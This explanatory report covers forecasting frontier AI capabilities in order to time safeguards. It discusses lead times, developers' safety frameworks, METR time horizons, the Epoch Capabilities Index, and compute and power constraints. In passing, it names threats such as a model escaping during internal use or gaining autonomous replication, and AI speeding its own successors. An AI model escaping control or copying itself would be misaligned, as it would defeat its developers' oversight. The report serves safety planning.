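# Will frontier AI keep improving, and how should safety work be timed?

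## Why safety work needs a forecast of AI capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. Each generation can do more than the last, and some of its abilities are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments want safeguards in place before a model gains abilities like these. But safeguards take months or years to build, so the people planning them have to forecast what models will be able to do by the time the work is finished.

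Anthropic's record shows that safeguards can take more than a year to build. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a policy describing the protections it would need for its next class of models, chiefly security good enough to stop criminals stealing a model and filters good enough to stop customers misusing one. The company was already preparing these measures, and it warned that the constraints "may become relevant in the next year or two". Thirteen months later its teams were still building the filters, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). They planned to screen requests and answers with software in real time, add slower and more thorough monitoring behind it, and set up a procedure for patching newly found ways around both. A company can't build all this in the week after a bad test result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) says the company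 plans ahead of the risks because many measures, such as hardening its security, "require adequate lead time to implement".

Lead time is the time from starting a safety measure to having it in working order. The safety margin is the time, or the amount of capability, that planners deliberately leave between the point where a safeguard must be ready and the point where they expect the danger. Together they give a simple rule:

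> latest start = expected arrival of the capability − lead time − safety margin

If a capability is 30 months away, the safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the planner wants six months to spare, work has to start within six months. Planners can estimate the build time from past projects and choose the margin themselves. Most of the difficulty is in forecasting when the capability will arrive.

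Building every safeguard now, without a forecast, would be expensive, and for some safeguards nobody yet knows what to build. In 2023 Anthropic declined to define protections more than one level ahead because it thought the definitions would almost certainly not last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

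### How developers produce capability

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, explains the two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, a developer feeds text into a neural network, a very large set of interconnected numerical parameters. The network predicts missing words, and software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of pieces of data, the network is a base model with broad knowledge but erratic output.

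Reinforcement learning comes next. In its older form, human raters pick the answers they find most useful, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more like them. The newer form uses problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning, and training reinforces that reasoning if the answer is right. This works best where answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics, programming and hacking. Hacking, one of the capabilities that most worry safety planners, is therefore among the skills that current training methods are best at improving.

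The gains from this second stage can be abrupt. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others can't, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to an existing base model, GPT-4o, to produce o1, which scored 70% in October 2024, about level with the specialists. Models also improve when they have more time to think about each question, or when developers add software that lets them use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

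Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grows more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as effective every year. Together, these gains increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. Anthropic defined effective compute in 2023 as roughly the number of operations that would have been needed to train the same model without any improvement in technique.

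Planners like effective compute because it puts hardware and ideas on one scale, but it tracks capability only loosely. A new tool, or extra training that takes little compute, can make a model more capable after the main training run is over. Anthropic's first policy therefore required tests every three months as well as after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI left the word "scaling" out of its policy's name because capability can rise dramatically without much increase in scale.

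### Three questions that people run together

The answer to "Will AI keep improving?" can depend on whether "improving" means scoring higher on benchmarks, becoming more useful in real work, or gaining particular dangerous capabilities.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, traces scores on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Since then, many leading models have scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them. Flat scores at that point reflect the limits of the test. Rising scores can also mislead, since the questions may have been in the models' training data.

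Scores are also hard to forecast. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours guide predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had reached the top of the scale by September 2026. The five-year forecast was off by about four years, even though the score is exactly defined and there was plenty of past data.

Usefulness in real work usually trails capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it later visibly changes the economy or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), so the RAND team warns against assuming that the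 delays will be as long as they were in the past. Models' abilities are also uneven. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

A labour ministry can watch how useful AI becomes and adjust as it goes. Safety planners have less room to wait, because a model that can break into networks is a hazard from the day it exists. A thief could copy it, or it could escape during internal use, before any customer has touched it. Planners therefore need to know when specific capabilities will appear, which is the hardest question to answer from a trend. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience of governments that the general trend of rapid improvement was predictable, but that it was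 very difficult to predict when AI would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He asked them to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous new power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost.

So rising scores give the planner some evidence about the date they need, but that evidence is sometimes weak. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities may come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Cyber safeguards may therefore be needed soon even if AGI is decades away.

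### What "progress continues" can mean

Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible between now and 2030: AI progress slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. AI keeps improving on the last two paths, and also on the first if progress slows without leveling off.

People in this field call the rate of progress constant when a quantity keeps doubling in the same amount of time, so each year's absolute gain is larger than the last. Progress accelerates when the doubling time shrinks. The usual argument for expecting acceleration is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on AI risk, Amodei reported that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and already speeding up work on its successors, though he allowed that AI might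 advance much less quickly than he imagined. If progress slows but continues, the doubling time lengthens and the dangerous capability still arrives, but later, unless progress levels off before reaching it.

The schedules diverge quickly. To apply the rule above with invented figures, suppose a capability is two years away at today's pace, the safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the planner wants a six-month margin.

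| Pace of progress | Capability arrives in | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24 months | Now |
| Accelerating, so the same gain takes half as long | 12 months | A year ago |
| Slower, so the same gain takes twice as long | 48 months | In two years |

A planner who assumes the constant rate of progress and starts today will have the safeguard in 18 months. If progress accelerates, the world is exposed for six months. If progress slows, the safeguard is ready 30 months early, which wastes some money and may mean rebuilding part of it for models that turned out differently. For a severe danger, being late is worse than being early, which is a reason to plan for faster progress than looks most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which planners use forecasts to lay out scenarios worth preparing for, rather than tuning the plan to a single date, and decide in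 advance which observations would require changing the plan.

### How forecasts entered safety planning

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a major developer. A safety framework is a published policy that defines capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic modeled the policy's levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of the tasks designed to reveal early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place.

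The policy included a safety margin, with tests meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the real danger point. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that margin lasts ln 6 / ln 12 ≈ 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. Anthropic's filters took more than thirteen months. A margin of that size could stop a company from passing a threshold unnoticed between tests, but a company that began building only when the warning came would still finish late, so it needed either a forecast or a willingness to stop. The factor of six was also uncertain. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of the margin, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it.

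OpenAI's December 2023 framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. Its requirements for security and safeguards applied once a model reached a given level, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. In one of the framework's hypothetical examples, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and then project that its cyberattack ability will be "critical" within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until the safeguards are ready.

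In May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described Google DeepMind's safety framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. It included "early warning evaluations" run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. They thought that models at the time did not yet pose these risks, but aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025. Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks before the next summit. They also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

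Promises to pause protect the public against bad forecasts. If a company will pause when its safeguards are late, a wrong date delays the company and loses it money but leaves the public no less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It replaced the commitment with a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and regular reports on risk, and has said that it remains free to pause if it sees fit. Williams and Freund doubted that it would ever have paused under the old policy, and they may well be right. Either way, there is now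 less to stop a company from going ahead with a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, so getting the date right matters more.

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it judged that its best model, Claude 2, did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The strongest models of December 2026 have solved research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades, found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and run elaborate hacking operations against real companies. They are further from human level in most other kinds of work, but 80,000 Hours finds that they are improving rapidly there too.

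## Measuring how fast models are improving

Predicting when models will gain a capability starts with measuring how fast they are improving now. No single benchmark stays useful for long enough, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Two measures avoid this problem by placing several years of models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

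### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The models of 2023 and 2026 have few useful tests in common, since a test that stretches the new ones is hopeless for the old. Epoch AI connects them through the models in between. If a 2024 model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new benchmark must be a good deal harder. With enough overlaps of this kind, a statistical procedure can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. Examiners use the same family of methods, item-response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the formula for a smaller index of maths questions:

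> chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies much the same model to scores on whole benchmarks.

Abilities estimated this way have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. One point is a twentieth of the difference in estimated ability between the two models.

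Epoch AI measures the trend by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record on release. Thirteen reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and their line rises 14 points a year. The line for the ten older, non-reasoning record-setters, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line used only data from before September, so the new model was a fair test of it. The line predicted a frontier score of 168 that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setter. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the interval. One result is not enough reason to revise the line, but a second like it would be hard to attribute to luck.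 Individual scores are also uncertain. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June with a 90% interval of 159 to 166, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 174 on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), points out that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity, but that this also makes its scores harder to interpret. METR ties its measure to human working time.

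METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as each task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it relied on an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, with tools for running code, and each attempt passes or fails.

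In a March 2026 note on its statistics, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

> chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and fitting finds the h and β that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Under the same equation, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

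A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, which means the curve is shallow. The model failed at some short tasks and succeeded at some very long ones.

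A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time the model spends working. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would have been quicker.

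METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, released in January 2026, METR (2026) found almost the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, which it rounds up to seven months. But the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The horizons have grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks. According to *AI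 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Testing for acceleration

Both measures appear to rise faster after 2024. That could be due to the starting point chosen for the trend line, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested the apparent speed-up more carefully using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the maths index described above, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

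Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. Others had a break in the line or bent upwards, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models only, compared its predictions with the scores of later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated this. The main test was the size of the error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways, for instance by counting only the big numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

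The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all provided strong evidence that progress had sped up. Overall, the most accurate predictions came from fitting one line to non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML may be the only one of the four measures not to show acceleration because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Epoch AI also suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best. The speed-up is therefore real, but it may be largely confined to the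 skills that developers have trained most intensively.

The size of the speedup is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began rising 40% faster in October 2024. The newer lines for the ECI rise by 6 points a year before the break and 14 after it, which implies that the pace well more than doubled. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well. Two straight lines mean that the pace increased once and has been steady since, while a hyperbola means that it is still increasing. The two fits are similar over the past two years but give very different forecasts for the next two.

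A future ceiling is just as hard to see in these data. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which starts as an exponential and then levels off. It decided against it because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and a curve fitted only to the early part of an S can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

### Extending the trends

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is

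> H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the doubling time and t is the time that has passed. Turned around, the time needed to reach a horizon H is t = d × log₂(H/H₀).

A common milestone is the work month, about 167 hours. Reaching it from the 16 hours of May 2026 requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. That takes about 24 months at seven months per doubling, until the spring of 2028, or about 14 months at four months per doubling, until the summer of 2027.

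If we start from the November update and count a working week as 40 hours, only 2.1 doublings remain. They would take about 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster, which brings the slower date forward to early 2028 and leaves the faster one in the summer of 2027. Doubling every four months would have raised the May figure of 16 hours to about 45 by November, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 29. The new figure is closer to the faster path, but METR changed the tasks in between, and the 16-hour figure was already uncertain.

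All these dates are earlier than METR's first projection. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) reported that METR had expected AI to be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years, if its results carried over to real work.

The main reason for the change is the choice of window, meaning which models go into the fit. These are the doubling times from METR's January 2026 release, with the same calculation for each:

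| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 16 hours to a work month | From 40 hours to a work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 9 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |

Changing the starting year for the same data more than halves the projected wait. A long window averages out the noise in individual models, but it mixes today's systems with GPT-2, which was trained very differently. A short window fits current methods better but rests on fewer models. Malo, Yu and Qiu (October 2026) based the projections in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of the software market, on the window since 2023, for which they found a doubling time of 129 days. They called the results extrapolations rather than forecasts of what customers would do.

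There is reason to expect the slower rate to return. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay written after the January release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It attributed much of the difference to the rapid scaling up of reinforcement learning from a small base. Once that training takes a sizable share of a developer's computing budget, it can't keep growing so much faster than the budget. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. For a schedule covering the next year, the doubling times measured over recent windows seem the better guide, with the one measured since 2019 as the slow case.

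The table extends the ECI by simple addition, starting from the record of 174 and running for two years, to November 2028. It pairs each gain with a past gain of about the same size to help show what the points mean.

| Pace | Points a year | Score in November 2028 | Past gain of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the current rate | 7 | 188 | GPT-4o (May 2024) to o1 (December 2024) |
| Current rate | 14 | 202 | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) |
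| Double the current rate | 28 | 230 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

The half rate is close to what Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, so it would mean a return to the old pace. The double rate also has some precedent. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The starting point matters less than the rate. Starting from the trend line's 168 instead of the record lowers every result by six points, while the half and double rates give results 42 points apart.

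Short windows give misleading estimates of the rate of improvement here too, because records come in steps. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data beat it before the end of August, so measuring the frontier over that summer would have shown no progress. Measuring from June to November instead gives a rise of about 27 points a year.

The two measures can also be used to check each other. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures. Naam thinks such conversions greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, but it is reassuring that the two sets of benchmarks agree.

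### How measurement errors affect the dates

The most obvious weakness of the time horizon in 2026 was a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR (2026) described the set as "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper bound on its ability, so the confidence interval around its estimated time horizon of 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR insisted that "extremely noisy" was a literal description of the estimate.

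An interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a work month. At four months per doubling, that is 15 months of progress, so one model's horizon is too uncertain to set a date from. The trend is more dependable because it draws on many models, and the longer tasks in the November update should help measure the newest models' horizons more precisely. The lengths of very long tasks will probably remain uncertain, since hiring several experts to spend a week or more on each is slow and expensive.

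The statistical methods also introduce errors. METR reported in its March note that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves lowers them by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. With the usual curve, failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it extended too far toward long tasks.

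Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, while the 50% horizon grew faster. Some of this divergence could come from the curve fitting, because a curve that is too shallow raises the 50% figure and lowers the 80% figure. Which figure a planner should watch depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry easily may be content with a model that succeeds half the time or less.

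The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest-looking tasks most, which inflates the strongest models' measured horizons. One attempt to correct for this reduced the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

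Some tasks may also have been in the models' training data, since about 15% of them are public. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

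Because growth is exponential, most of these errors matter less than they seem to. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three quarters of a doubling, which delays a forecast by three months if the doubling time is four months. Errors that inflate only the newest models' horizons also steepen the trend, but not by much. From the start of 2024 to Opus 4.6, an 89-day doubling time gives 8.6 doublings. Removing three quarters of a doubling lengthens the doubling time to roughly 97 days, a far smaller change than fitting the trend over a different period can make.

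In their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's data, which covered 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the time a task takes a person tracks its difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. When they allowed that amount to vary, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's plot shows both as tenfold jumps. Their curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

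The flat stretch doesn't appear to explain away any of the fast growth since 2024, though models of the GPT-4 era passed through it. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points lined up almost exactly with METR's. The competing methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth.

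They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in step with human time for tasks longer than a day. Horizons could jump with little real improvement if difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, or stall while models keep getting better if it rises steeply. Both routes to a work month pass through this range, where the relationship between difficulty and task length is unknown, so a forecast of "month-long tasks by summer 2027" is less secure as a statement about ability than the smooth trend line suggests.

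Changing the tasks also changes the measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR had scored on both its original tasks and the January 2026 set. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). METR also found that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it switched tasks. Some of the apparent speed-up between the 2025 and 2026 reports therefore came from the change in tasks, and the November update has changed them again. Costa recommends testing a planned group of models on both versions whenever a benchmark changes, and estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

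Costa's audit, which he closed in August 2026, covered 62 AI systems and 71 substantive measurements. METR produced 52 of the measurements (73%). These share tasks, marking and statistical choices, so a mistake in any of these would affect all of them, and they don't count as independent confirmations. The ECI gives some independent support, though its benchmarks lean towards the same kinds of work. Costa wants forecasters to state which version of which test a date depends on, and to include the test's own uncertainty in their forecasts.

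Neither measure adequately covers work that a program can't grade. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Planners can rely on these trends for well-defined technical work, including much hacking, but the trends are weaker evidence about dangers that depend on judgment or physical skill.

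Costa also tried to relate capability to the computing power used in training. Only seven of his 62 systems had public figures for both training compute and METR's time horizon, and he found no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. The published trends therefore plot capability against time, so they can't show how much of the growth depends on increases in training compute.

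## Checking whether compute, money, power and data can keep growing

The usual argument that progress won't stop soon is that models have become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and that developers can keep adding compute for some years, so capability will probably keep rising.

### Does capability depend on compute?

Compute, budgets, staff and algorithms have all grown together since 2019, so any of them could be behind the rise in capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to isolate compute by studying two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over about a 10,000-fold range of compute.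 A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them. The line bent down slightly at the top, but less so after they corrected for Meta training its largest Llama models on too little text for their size. Whitfill et al. don't call this evidence decisive, because they had only two families and estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

They also modelled how algorithms improve. In their model the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers raise A by running experiments, which take compute of their own:

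> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. The growth of both A and C then depends on the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

The model assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by compute and never by a shortage of researchers, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers could drive progress by themselves with a fixed stock of chips. It also fits recent history poorly, because METR found that the acceleration since 2024 did not come from faster growth in compute. Compute clearly matters, but other factors also affect how fast AI improves.

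### The 2024 forecast and the record since

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, usually written 2e25, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Staying on that trend meant a run of 2e29 by 2030, some 10,000 times GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

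| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacture | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

It concluded that 2e29 was likely to be feasible, with power the tightest constraint and chips next. A year later, in a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI projected about 1e29 on current trends, according to its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*

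The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives almost exactly that figure, so the forecast held for its first year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models from after early 2025. If growth continues from Grok 4, a run of 2e29 would arrive in late 2029 at fourfold a year, at the end of 2030 at threefold, and in early 2032 at 2.5-fold. Which rate is most likely depends on the supply of inputs, and the 2026 data on inputs are much better than the data on training runs.

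### Power and chips

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run by scaling up from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and about 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two, and training for three times as long by a factor of three. That leaves about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. In a later study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

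OpenAI rented 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and uses a third of it, or 4 gigawatts, for training, it will reach the bottom of the 2030 range more than two years early.

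The electricity grid expands slowly. A new US transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited about five years for a connection. But developers can build gas or solar plants beside a data centre in under two years. Epoch AI expects the power supply for a 2030 training run to cost only about 40% as much as the chips, so developers can afford to do this. In 2025, Epoch AI thought power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028.

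Local opposition has since become a bigger worry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that US voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US capacity due in 2028. New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so losing 30% of one year's additions would delay them by about five months.

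Chip supply is ahead of the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI calculated that a 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100s or equivalent chips. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million by 2030. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

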